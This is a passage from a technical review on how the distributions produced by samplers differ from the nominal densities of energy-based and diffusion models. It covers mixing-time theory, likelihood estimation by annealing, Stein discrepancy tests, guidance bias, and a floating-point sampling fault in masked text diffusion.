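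In the digit machine trained with k = 10,000, the correlation time grew to roughly 1,000 steps, so ten steps remove only about 1% of an error that decays at this rate. The fixed-point argument from 2005 still applies to a machine like this, but the measurements that suggested the bias was harmless do not.

The small experiments were also less likely to miss misplaced probability, because six visible units have only 64 possible states and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton calculated the probability of every one. Nobody can do this for 784 pixels, and the loss of 4.6 in the example above is small compared with the differences between training methods.

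The results from 2021 do not contradict those of 2005, which concerned only nominal densities and not what a sampler produces from noise.

### What mathematicians have proved about mixing times

The growth of mixing times during training is an experimental finding. Proofs exist only for special kinds of restricted Boltzmann machine with fixed weights.

An earlier bound by Tosh covers machines with small weights. It applies when the largest sum of absolute weights on any visible unit, multiplied by the largest such sum on any hidden unit, is below 4. The mixing time then grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. In a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units and weights of equal size, each weight would have to be smaller than 0.0032, so the machine could learn very little.

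In *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024) analysed a machine with n units in each layer, no biases, and the same weight, c/n, between every visible and hidden unit. They proved that the mixing time grows logarithmically with n when c is above a threshold of about −5.87, polynomially at the threshold, and exponentially below it.

Strong negative weights prevent both layers from being active together. At c = −8, a large machine typically has about 45% of the units on in one layer and 3% in the other. Either layer can be the active one, but for the layers to swap roles, the chain has to pass through improbable states in which both are equally active. These states become exponentially rarer as n grows.

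Chains can mix much faster when the weights are positive. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid Mixing in Positively Weighted Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, proved that the mixing time is at most a power of the logarithm of the number of units, however large the weights are, if no bias is negative and every nonzero weight is larger than some positive constant. Under these conditions, no bias or weight makes units less likely to be on, so the chain isn't slowed by terms that oppose each other.

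The condition on the biases is important. The earlier two-unit machine with the energy gap of 7 has a positive weight of 14, but a bias of −7 on each unit cancels it, so 00 and 11 are equally probable and the chain gets stuck in one or the other. Feng and colleagues also cite proofs that with sufficiently negative weights, mixing can take exponentially long and sampling is NP-hard.

Machines trained on images generally have weights of both signs, so these theorems do not establish how fast such machines mix. The theorems do show that the number of units alone is a poor predictor of mixing time. Mixing time also depends on the signs and sizes of the weights, and training changes both.

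### When slow chains and growing weights reinforce each other

Larger weights can slow the chain, and a slow chain gives worse updates, which may enlarge the weights further. In *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, Süleymanoğlu (2026) proves a conditional version of this. If the total input to every unit grows without limit while the sampling temperature stays fixed, the units eventually stop changing. If the frozen samples then have different moments from the data, each update moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, so they grow without limit.

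The theorems do not show that ordinary training reaches this state. Süleymanoğlu also proves that weight decay keeps the parameters bounded.

The proposed remedy is to adjust the temperature during training according to how often the units change. In experiments on MNIST digits, this raised the average log-probability of a test image from −714 to −685. However, a model that makes every pixel black or white with equal probability would score 784 × log(1/2), or −543. By the reported estimates, all the trained machines scored worse than this, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the remedy helps a good model.

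Tulinski and colleagues tracked the weights and the chain together in their spherical Boltzmann machine, whose outputs are lists of real numbers whose squares have a fixed sum. They used methods from statistical physics to derive equations for very large machines. The derivations are not rigorous, but simulations of finite machines agree with the equations.

In this model, the data strengthen the weights along the data's main direction of variation. The samples should counteract this once they vary in that direction too. If the persistent chain moves too slowly, they do so too late and the weights overshoot. The model comes close to the best distribution it could have learned with perfect sampling, then gets worse and settles at a poorer one. Stopping training early therefore gives a better model, but it has no benefit when the chain is fast enough.

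Tulinski and colleagues simulated the same effect in an ordinary Boltzmann machine with 12 units, which is small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They used a single persistent chain and measured the strongest pattern in the weights by the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. The eigenvalue rose to 1.67 when they redrew one unit per weight update, compared with 1.32 when they redrew 120. The exact solution also gave 1.32.

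Another test, in a small restricted Boltzmann machine, replaced the slow chain with exact samples from the nominal density but refreshed them just as rarely. Much of the damage remained, which suggests that slow mixing is only part of the cause. Samples that were correct when drawn become misleading if training keeps using them while the weights change.

Tulinski and colleagues also trained models of protein sequences, which were too large for exact calculation. With one chain and one position redrawn per update, the largest eigenvalue ended 57% too high for artificial proteins and at 3.6 times the correct value for a real protein family. For the artificial proteins, the overshoot disappeared with about 64 chains. Standard training on such data uses about 500 chains, and they report no visible effect at that number.

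This overshoot is therefore different from the bias caused by stopping chains too early, which averaging over more chains does not remove. Decelle and colleagues used 500 chains for every update, but the machines they trained with short runs still produced worse samples when run for longer than in training.

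## How can the gap be measured and reduced?

No single test measures the whole gap between the nominal density and the sampled distribution in a large model, because neither the normalising constant Z nor a fully converged sample is available. Researchers therefore combine partial tests of different distributions. They can reduce the gap by training with more accurate averages over the nominal density or by adapting the model to its sampler, but in large models both methods leave some error.

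| Test | Input | Distribution examined | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed importance sampling | Energy function, test data | Nominal density | Probable regions that its chains do not reach |
| Reverse annealing | Energy function, test data | Output of an annealed sampler | Faults of the nominal density that this sampler does not share |
| Image scores such as FID | Generated and real images | Sampled distribution | Faults of the nominal density, copied training images |
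| Kernel Stein discrepancy | Samples, gradient of the energy | Nominal density, compared with the samples | Wrong proportions between separated modes |

Decelle and colleagues ran chains from two different starts. Comparing such chains can show that a sampler has not converged, but it does not measure how well either distribution fits the data.

### Annealed importance sampling

Salakhutdinov and Murray estimated Z by annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal had introduced in 2001. The method starts from a distribution whose constant is easy to calculate, such as one where every unit is on with probability 1/2. It then moves to the model's distribution through a series of intermediate ones, proportional to exp(−βE(x)), with β rising from 0 to 1. One run goes as follows:

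1. Draw a state x from the easy distribution and set a weight equal to that distribution's constant.
2. Raise β slightly and multiply the weight by exp(−(increase in β) × E(x)).
3. Update x with an MCMC step that leaves the distribution at the new β unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The estimate of Z is the average weight over many runs. It is unbiased for any number of intermediate distributions, even if the chain stays far from convergence.

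But the likelihood depends on log Z, and the log of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average. In the two-unit machine with exp(w) = 3, Z is 6. Suppose β goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. The easy distribution has a normalizing constant of 4, so the weight is 4 if the run starts at 00, 01 or 10, and 12 if it starts at 11. The average weight is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6, which equals Z. The average log weight, however, is 1.66, while log 6 is 1.79. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, a single run overstates every log-probability by 0.13 on average.

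More runs and more intermediate distributions shrink this error but do not change its direction. *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2014) notes that the chance of overestimating log Z by more than b is below exp(−b), which is under 1% for b = 5. No such limit applies to underestimates. If one region holds 99% of the nominal probability and no run reaches it, the estimate of Z is about 100 times too small, and the reported log-probabilities are 4.6 too high.

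### Scoring the annealed sampler as a model

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov obtained an estimate that errs in the other direction by treating the annealed chain as a generator. Running steps 1 to 4 and keeping only the final image gives a sampler with a fixed start, update rule and number of steps. Reverse annealing estimates how probable a test image is under this sampler's output distribution.

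Adding up every path that ends at the image would take too long, so the method starts at the image, draws the hidden units and runs the updates backwards, with β falling from 1 to 0. The weight starts as the sum of exp(−E) over all states of the hidden units, with the image held fixed, divided by the easy distribution's normalising constant. Each time β falls, the method multiplies the weight by the current state's unnormalised probability at the new β divided by its value at the old β. The average weight is the probability of the image under the annealed sampler.

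The log of this average is also biased downward, but here the bias leads to an underestimate of the likelihood. As the number of intermediate distributions grows, the annealed sampler approaches the nominal density, so the two estimates should converge to the same value, one from above and one from below.

Burda and colleagues tested both methods on machines trained on MNIST digits, with 100,000 intermediate distributions. They started either from uniform noise or from "base rates", where each pixel is on as often as in the training data. The figures are average log-probabilities of a test image:

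| Training | Hidden units | Annealing, from noise | Reverse, from noise | Annealing, from base rates | Reverse, from base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 20 | −164.51 | −165.33 | −164.50 | −164.11 |
| CD-1 | 500 | −106.52 | −150.78 | −124.09 | −124.77 |
| CD-25 | 500 | −86.42 | −88.51 | −86.35 | −86.39 |
| Persistent CD | 500 | −99.99 | −101.07 | −101.28 | −101.26 |

For the large CD-1 machine, the two estimates from noise differ by 44. The estimates from base rates show that ordinary annealing from noise overstated the log-probability by at least about 17. This error might have gone unnoticed with ordinary annealing alone, because its estimates can seem to level off as the number of intermediate distributions grows.

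Agreement between ordinary and reverse annealing is good evidence, but there may still be a region that the annealed chains never reach. If that region holds 99% of the nominal probability, ordinary annealing overstates the log-probabilities under the nominal density by 4.6. Reverse annealing would then give nearly the same figure, so both would be wrong about the density. The figure would be about right for the annealed sampler, which puts almost no probability in that region and so makes the test images about 100 times as probable as the nominal density does.

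The small CD-1 machine had a milder fault of this kind. Its nominal density put 93% of the probability on a single configuration of the hidden units. With only a few intermediate distributions, the annealed sampler fitted the test images better than the density did. Adding more intermediate distributions brought the sampler closer to the density but worsened its fit. The same happened with a deep Boltzmann machine (one with several hidden layers) trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Its annealed sampler's log-likelihood was at least 6 higher than its density's.

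*Sandwiching the Marginal Likelihood Using Bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2016) gives upper and lower bounds on a model's likelihood, but only for data simulated from that model.

### Why likelihood and samples can disagree

Even an exact likelihood would leave the quality of the samples uncertain, as we saw with the machine that had 99% of its probability on meaningless shapes. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes the same point with a mixture, 0.01p + 0.99q, of a good density p and a useless one q, such as white noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most 4.61 lower than p's. On 32 by 32 pixel colour images, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands, so this loss would hardly affect the mixture's ranking.

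If q instead produces near-copies of training images, 99% of the mixture's outputs look real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61. A model that only adds imperceptible noise to stored training images produces excellent samples but has a very poor likelihood on new images. Comparing samples with their nearest training images catches only crude copying. In one example, shifting a photograph by two pixels changed its nearest neighbour.

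Some researchers have estimated likelihood from samples alone by placing a small Gaussian around each sample and calculating the probability of test images under the resulting mixture. On MNIST, Theis and colleagues report a score of 313 for a simple k-means model and 243 for samples from the true distribution. Higher scores are supposed to be better, so this method ranks the k-means model above the true distribution.

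A model that produces poor samples can still be good for other uses. Under the mixture, the probability that an image x came from p is 1/(1 + 99q(x)/p(x)). If log p(x) is 100 higher than log q(x), this probability is almost exactly 1. The mixture can therefore classify a real image or fill in its missing pixels about as well as p alone.

### Comparing samples with a density

A direct measurement of the gap has to compare the sampler's outputs with the nominal density. The kernel Stein discrepancy does this without Z. It uses the slope of the log-density, s(x), which equals minus the gradient of the energy. In one dimension, for any smooth function f for which f(x)p(x) vanishes at infinity,

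average of [s(x)f(x) + f′(x)] over p = 0

because the quantity inside the average, multiplied by p(x), is the derivative of f(x)p(x), whose integral is zero. For samples from another distribution, the average generally differs from zero.

The Gaussian model from the section on short runs illustrates this. Its chains started at zero and ran for a time of 0.6, which gave J = 0.314 and a nominal variance of 3.19. With s(x) = −0.314x and f(x) = x, the average is 1 − 0.314 × (variance of the samples). This average is zero for samples from the nominal density and 0.686 for the short run's outputs, which have a variance of 1.

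One function f can miss a difference that another would reveal, so Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, take the largest discrepancy over a broad family of functions, defined by a kernel (a measure of similarity between two points). This maximum has an exact formula, an average over pairs of samples. To judge whether a value is too large to be due to chance, they recalculate it many times with random weights on the samples. Under mild conditions, the test detects any fixed difference given enough samples.

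The test measures the gap between sampler and density when it is run on the sampler's outputs, and how well the density fits the data when it is run on real data.

Researchers have since extended the test. *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2021) describes versions for binary units, where derivatives do not exist, that use differences in log-probability instead. Martinez-Taboada (2024), in *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, developed a version that an examiner can monitor continuously and stop at any time, and tried it on restricted Boltzmann machines and other models. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) tests whether any parameters in a model family fit the data, rather than just one chosen setting.

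### Missing modes

The Stein test can miss the most serious failure of a short chain, which is to leave out a mode. Suppose the density is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 6, and all the samples come from the one at 0. The slopes of the mixture's log-density and the single Gaussian's log-density differ by about 0.0000001 at x = 0 and by 0.015 at x = 2. The difference becomes large near the midpoint, x = 3, but only about one sample in 740 lies beyond that point.

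Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) ran this experiment in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, with 1,000 samples and a 5% false-alarm rate. Once the modes were about 6 apart, the test rejected the samples hardly more often than it would have rejected correct ones. The paper also proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the modes. The proof covers a broad class of kernels, though the choice of kernel has some effect. In a similar example, *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found one standard kernel more stable than another at detecting a mode with too few samples.

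Langevin dynamics has the same weakness, because it also uses only the gradient of the energy. If a Langevin chain stays in one mode, the gradients along its path contain almost no information about the other mode, and running the Stein test on the chain's outputs provides no more.

Liu and colleagues propose moving the samples before testing them, using MCMC steps that jump between modes and leave the density unchanged. These steps preserve the distribution of correct samples but change the distribution of samples that have the wrong proportions across modes. This raised the detection rate in the two-mode experiment to almost 100%. However, the jumps rely on a preliminary search for the modes, so a mode that the search misses can still go undetected.

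### Longer, persistent and coupled chains

The simplest way to reduce the gap is to run longer chains during training, or at least at the end, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton did when they switched to maximum likelihood for the final stage. Persistent chains spread the computation over many updates, but *Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Structured Output Prediction* (2012) rules them out for machines that predict an output from an input, since each input defines a different distribution. Parallel tempering, which *Population-Contrastive-Divergence* (2015) describes, runs copies of a chain at several temperatures and lets them swap states. The copies on flatter energy surfaces cross barriers more easily, but each sample takes more computation because every copy has to take a step.

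Coupled chains can remove the bias of a finite run altogether. Let f be the quantity to average and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the states of a chain. The average of f over the nominal density equals the average of

f(x₀) + [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + ...

In the two-unit machine with exp(w) = 3, let f be 1 at state 11 and 0 elsewhere. When a chain starts at 00, the average of f is 0, and the next three passes add 0.375, 0.117 and 0.007. The average is then almost exactly the correct value of 0.5.

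The sum never ends, but a second chain y makes it finite. This chain follows the same random law and stays one step behind. Shared random numbers make the chains likely to meet, and once they have met they stay together. If xₜ equals yₜ₋₁ from some time τ onwards, the estimate is

f(x₀) + [f(x₁) − f(y₀)] + ... + [f(x_{τ−1}) − f(y_{τ−2})]

Replacing f(xₜ₋₁) with f(yₜ₋₁) does not change the average, because both states have the same distribution, and every term from τ onwards is zero.

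*Unbiased Contrastive Divergence Algorithm for Training Energy-Based Latent Variable Models* (Qiu, Zhang and Wang, 2020) used such estimates in place of the CD average, which removes the bias from each update. However, the added differences increase the noise, and the running time varies at random. *End-to-end Training of Deep Boltzmann Machines by Unbiased Contrastive Divergence* (Taniguchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) found that Gibbs sampling chains take a very long time to meet in models with many units.

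Their alternative starts both chains at the same low-energy state and proposes completely random new states. The chains almost always reject these proposals and stay put, so they count as having met after one step. Deep Boltzmann machines trained this way, without the usual layer-by-layer pretraining, reached an FID of 10.33 on MNIST, comparable to that of a generative adversarial network.

This result does not show that the bias is gone in practice. When the chains meet after one step, the estimate is f at the starting state. The average is correct only because of very large corrections from the very rare runs in which a chain accepts a proposal. If such a run occurs once in a million estimates and training uses 100,000 estimates, there is about a 90% chance that training includes no such runs.

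### Keeping the right proportions between modes

Carbone, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality*, keep persistent chains but give each one a weight. Whenever an update changes the energy function, they multiply the weight of a chain at x by

exp(old energy of x − new energy of x)

with a further correction for the finite Langevin step. This is annealed importance sampling with the successive models of the training run as its intermediate distributions. The Jarzynski equality, a result from statistical physics, guarantees that the weighted averages equal those over the current nominal density, however slowly the chains mix.

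Suppose training raises exp(w) from 3 to 12 in the two-unit machine. Under the old density, half the chains are at 11. Their weight becomes 12/3 = 4, and the weight of the rest stays at 1. The weighted share of 11 is then 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which is its probability under the new density, although no chain has moved. The average weight is 2.5, and multiplying the old Z of 6 by this gives the new Z of 15. The method therefore also tracks the likelihood during training, with almost no extra computation.

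The equality is exact only for infinitely many chains. As the weights grow unequal, a few chains dominate the averages. The effective number of chains is the actual number multiplied by the ratio (average weight)²/(average squared weight), and this ratio is 0.74 in the example. When the effective number falls too low, the method resamples the chains in proportion to their weights and then makes the weights equal again. Reweighting cannot help with a region that contains no chains, which is also the main weakness of annealed importance sampling. Carbone and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with deliberately unequal numbers of each digit, and it was the only method in the comparison that recovered the correct proportions.

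*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) addresses the same problem without running chains during training. The method adds different amounts of noise to the data and learns an energy function for each noise level. One part of the training loss fits the slopes of the log-densities, which hardly depend on how probability is divided between separated modes. The other part uses the energies to classify each example by noise level. This classification depends on the densities themselves, so dividing the probability wrongly increases the loss. The paper proves that only the true distributions minimise the combined loss.

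### Restoring the dropped term

In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) estimate the gradient term that Hinton dropped and find that it is not negligible in their image models. The term accounts for how a change in the parameters changes the samples. Its first part favours samples with low energy, and they calculate it by differentiating through the last Langevin step. The second part favours variety, which they estimate from each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour among 100 earlier samples. They acknowledge that this estimate is poor in high dimensions and use it mainly to stop the samples from collapsing.

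The restored term made training more stable and made some restrictions on the network unnecessary. It corrects the update for Hinton's objective, but minimising that objective is not the same as maximising likelihood, as the two-unit machine showed.

Du and colleagues made another change that may widen the gap. Between Langevin steps, they flip, rescale, blur or recolour the images to help the chains explore, and they always accept the result. These moves do not generally preserve the nominal density, so the sampler may not converge to it even if it runs forever.

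### Adapting the model to its sampler

The methods so far try to bring training closer to the nominal density. A model that will only be used with its sampler has to meet a weaker requirement, such as giving good results over a range of running times. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) train for this in a network that solves puzzles by gradient descent on a learned energy. They draw the number of steps and the step size at random for each segment of training, so that the energy does not depend on one schedule. The system solves 99.9% of puzzles in a difficult Sudoku collection, though that result reflects the whole design, not just the random schedules. Because the training loss rewards correct answers and does not fit a probability density, the result is not evidence that random schedules would correct a learned density.

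A calculation with the earlier Gaussian model suggests that random run lengths would help less than longer fixed runs. Training with a fixed time of 0.6 gives a nominal variance of 3.19, although the data have a variance of 1. If each run instead lasts 0.6 or 2 with equal probability, the nominal variance falls to 1.28. The sampled variance is then 0.78 at the shorter time and 1.22 at the longer one, so it matches the data only on average. A fixed time of 1.3 needs the same computation on average and gives a nominal variance of 1.11.

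*Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (Kubo and Goto, 2026) adjusts the density to the sampler. The sampler updates all units at once, which makes it much faster than Gibbs sampling. Its outputs approximately follow a density proportional to exp(−βE(x)), but the inverse temperature β varies from one machine to another.

They estimate β from the hidden units, which take the values −1 and 1. With the visible units fixed, a hidden unit's average should be tanh(β × its total input). If the input is 0.5 and the unit averages 0.3 in the samples, β is about 0.62. Training then uses this value in the model's own density.

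On ten random machines with 15 units, the KL divergence from the samples to the best-fitting density of this form averaged 0.07, compared with 0.09 for Gibbs sampling with the same number of steps. Kubo and Goto tuned a noise setting of their sampler separately for each machine, so the comparison somewhat favours it. They have no proof that the sampler's outputs follow such a density exactly.

A single temperature can correct a density only if it is too flat or too steep by the same factor everywhere. For the Gaussian model with a nominal variance of 3.19 and a sampled variance of 1, β = 3.19 closes the gap. The three-dimensional example from the same section had sampled variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.8 and nominal variances of 0.51, 1.26 and 9.3. Matching each direction requires β values of about 1.02, 1.26 and 5.2, so no single value closes the gap.

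## Do diffusion models have a gap between density and sampler?

Diffusion models also have a gap between density and sampler, but it arises differently from the one in contrastive divergence (CD). A single trained network defines several distributions, one for each procedure that uses it to turn noise into data. These distributions would be identical if the network were exact and the steps infinitely small. Ordinary diffusion training never runs the sampler, so the sampler's errors enter only at generation, and training does not adjust the parameters to compensate for them.

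### From noise to data

Training adds Gaussian noise of a random strength to a training image, and the network learns to estimate that noise. At each noise level, the best possible estimate determines the score, which is the slope of the log-density of the noisy images. Diffusion training is therefore score matching at many noise levels.

Generation starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, in one of two standard ways. Let t be the variance of the noise. A small step that lowers t by d is

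random process: new x = x + d × score + √d × (Gaussian noise)

flow: new x = x + ½ × d × score

The random process adds fresh noise at every step. The flow is deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the image. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced the flow and showed that, with exact scores, it has the same distribution as the random process at every noise level. The flow can run backwards, from an image to noise, and tracking how much it stretches or compresses the space gives the probability density of the image. This exact calculation isn't possible for the random process, so researchers usually report the flow's likelihood.

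### One network, two distributions

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that the two distributions coincide if the network's output is the exact score of some diffusion process that ends in the right noise. They add that a trained network will not meet this condition exactly.

A Gaussian example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the data have variance 1 and the noise grows to a variance of 99, so the sampler starts from a total variance of 100. The exact score is −x/(1 + t). Now suppose the network's score is 10% too small at every noise level. The outputs have these variances:

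| Procedure | Exact network | Score 10% too small |
|---|---|---|
| Random process, tiny steps | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Flow, tiny steps | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Flow, 100 steps | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Flow, 10 steps | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The last two rows use the simplest solver, with equal steps in the standard deviation of the noise. The exact flow divides the starting variance by 100. The flawed flow divides it by only 100^0.9, which leaves a variance of 1.58. The random process does better because it pulls twice as hard towards the centre and adds fresh noise, which together erase much of the error from earlier steps.

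Song and colleagues also proved that, if the training loss weights the noise levels in a particular way, the KL divergence from the data to the random process is at most that loss plus a term for any mismatch in the starting noise. In the example that term is zero, so the limit is the weighted loss, 0.023. The random process has a divergence of 0.011, which is within the limit. The theorem does not cover the flow, whose divergence is 0.046, twice the limit.

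Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* that the flow's divergence equals the same bound plus a term that depends on the difference between the network's score and the true score of the flow's own distribution. Ordinary training does not control this term.

They illustrated the problem with an existing model of CIFAR-10 photographs. Samples from its random process were excellent for the time, with an FID of 2.42, but its flow needed 3.66 bits per dimension to encode a test image. Each colour value of each pixel is one dimension, and fewer bits are better. Training that also matched higher derivatives of the score reduced this to 3.38, with an FID of 2.95. That saves about 860 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. The FID is computed from the random process and the bits per dimension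 from the flow, so the two figures reported for each model describe different distributions.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, whenever reweighting the loss improved the bound for the random process, the flow's likelihood improved too, but image quality often got worse. For one CIFAR-10 model, the flow's negative log-likelihood fell from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension while the FID of its samples rose from 3.98 to 6.03. Both figures describe the flow, so this is an example of the disagreement between likelihood and sample quality that Theis and colleagues described, rather than a gap between two distributions.

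### Too few steps

The number of steps matters even when the network is exact. In the Gaussian example, ten steps produce less than half the correct variance, and a single step produces a variance of 0.01. A single step moves each noisy point to the average of all the data that could have led to it, which for images would be a blurry image.

Errors from the network and from the solver can also cancel. With ten steps, the flawed network gives a variance of 0.84 and the exact one gives 0.44, so the flawed network would look better in a comparison of ten-step samples.

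*Optimal Stepsize for Diffusion Sampling* (2025) measured the effect on ImageNet photographs by comparing images from shorter runs with those from 200 steps. With DDIM, a common way of discretising the flow, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means more alike) fell as follows:

| Steps | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Typical pixel error, as a share of the brightness range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.3 | 2% |
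| 20 | 26.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 20.9 | 9% |
| 5 | 16.0 | 16% |

Optimising the spacing of the ten steps raised the ratio from 20.9 to 22.8. The ratio measures how much an image changes, and a changed image may look just as good.

The results hardly changed beyond 200 steps. Short-run energy models get worse with extra steps because training fits their parameters to a short run, whereas an ordinary diffusion network estimates a score that does not depend on the number of sampling steps.

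### What guidance samples

Most image generators do not use the network's score for a prompt directly. They use guidance, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) obtains two scores from one network, one with the prompt and one with an empty token in its place. The sampler then follows

guided score = γ × (score with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (score without it)

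With γ = 1 this is ordinary sampling for the prompt. Larger values usually give images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

At each noise level, the guided score is the slope of the log of a tilted density, proportional to

p(x given the prompt)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that the finished images do not, in general, follow the tilted density of clean images. A correct sampler would need the scores that result from tilting the clean density first and then adding noise. Guidance adds noise to the two densities first and then tilts, which gives a different result.

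Their simplest example is Gaussian. The data have variance 2 without the prompt and variance 1 with it, and the mean is zero in both cases. Tilting combines the inverse variances with weights γ and 1 − γ:

1/(tilted variance) = γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × ½

so the tilted variance is 2/(γ + 1). For the flow, let the starting noise have a large variance T. The score with the prompt would multiply the variance by 1/(1 + T), and the score without it by 2/(2 + T). Guidance raises these factors to the powers γ and 1 − γ, so the flow ends at

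T × (1/(1 + T))^γ × (2/(2 + T))^(1−γ)

which approaches 2^(1−γ) as T grows. For the random process, Bradley and Nakkiran obtain (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1).

| γ | Tilted density | Random process | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Every score in this example is exact and the steps are infinitely small, so neither training nor a better solver would close the gap. For large γ, the random process has about half the variance of the tilted density. (The paper's text has "twice", but its formulas give half.)

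Rescaling the outputs would not fix the problem in general. In a second example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the prompt selects one of them. The tilted density is almost the same as the density of the selected cluster, but both guided samplers produce samples with a shifted mean, and the flow also distorts the shape of the distribution.

Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out that, in the limit of small steps, the guided random process alternates between a flow step for the prompt and a Langevin step towards a tilted density with exponent 2γ − 1. For γ = 3 that exponent is 5, and the corresponding clean density has variance 0.33 in the Gaussian example. The sampler's output has variance 0.39 because the sampler takes only one small Langevin step at each noise level before the target changes, so the Markov chain formed by these steps does not converge.

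For the guided flow, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact output density. It is the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × A)

where A adds up the squared difference between the two scores along the path that leads to x, weighted by the rate at which noise enters at each level. The factor penalises images whose paths cross regions where the scores disagree strongly. In the Gaussian example with γ = 3 it equals exp(−x²), which halves the variance from 0.5 to 0.25, as in the table. Because the correction builds up along the path, varying γ during sampling changes the output distribution. Jiang and Ma used this to design a schedule that reduced the oversaturated colours of strong guidance in three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

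Guidance has the same problem in discrete data. In a worked example from *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the outputs deviate from the tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength.

A user who needs the tilted density itself therefore needs another method. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) presents one for data made up of strings of −1s and 1s, when the tilt is linear in x. In that case, the correct denoiser for the tilted density is the original denoiser applied to a shifted and rescaled input. Ordinary training doesn't cover such inputs, so McDonald and Bartlett also train the network on randomly rescaled data.

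### A rounding error that improved the scores

Masked diffusion models apply the same idea to text, with hidden tokens (words or parts of words) in place of noise. The network learns to predict hidden tokens from visible ones. Generation starts with every position masked, and the network fills them in over many steps.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found that a numerical fault had distorted the evaluation of masked diffusion models. Researchers had judged the generated text by its generative perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Lower is considered better, but repetitive text can also score well. By this measure, masked models seemed to overtake left-to-right language models at around 2,000 sampling steps.

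The code chose each token by adding a random number, −log(−log u), to each option's log-probability and taking the highest total. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this selects every option with its proper probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the largest value of u below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24), so the random number cannot exceed about 16.6. An improbable option needs a large random number to win, so the cap shifts probability towards the likelier options. Lowering the model's temperature setting has a similar effect.

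In the first of 2,048 steps, each position has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled, so a token to which the network gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 should appear at a given position about once in 20 million tries. The cap removes about 70% of this probability, while a token with probability one half loses almost nothing. Adding steps increases the error because each position is less likely to be filled in a given step, although in theory more steps should make sampling more accurate.

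Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the arithmetic and generating eight texts with each version. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens within a text.

| Arithmetic | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.2 |
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.1 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap imposed | 5.12 | 28.6 |

The third row is strong evidence that the cap is the cause, although the sample is only eight texts. In larger comparisons with the fault corrected, the masked models had a perplexity of about 100, while left-to-right models with the same design and training data had a perplexity below 40. The most extreme 32-bit result, a perplexity below 15 after nearly 50,000 steps, came from text that repeated the word "lane" over and over. The sampler's numerical precision had reversed the ranking of the two kinds of model without changing their parameters.

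Extra steps can reduce diversity for other reasons. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) studied text models that add Gaussian noise to numerical representations of words. When the network also received its previous estimate as input, more steps lowered both perplexity and diversity. The paper attributes this to a mismatch that grows with the number of steps.

### Filling in several tokens at once

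Zheng and colleagues showed that filling one random position at a time is equivalent to running masked diffusion with infinitely many steps. Developers often fill several positions per step to save time, but this introduces an error even when the network is perfect.

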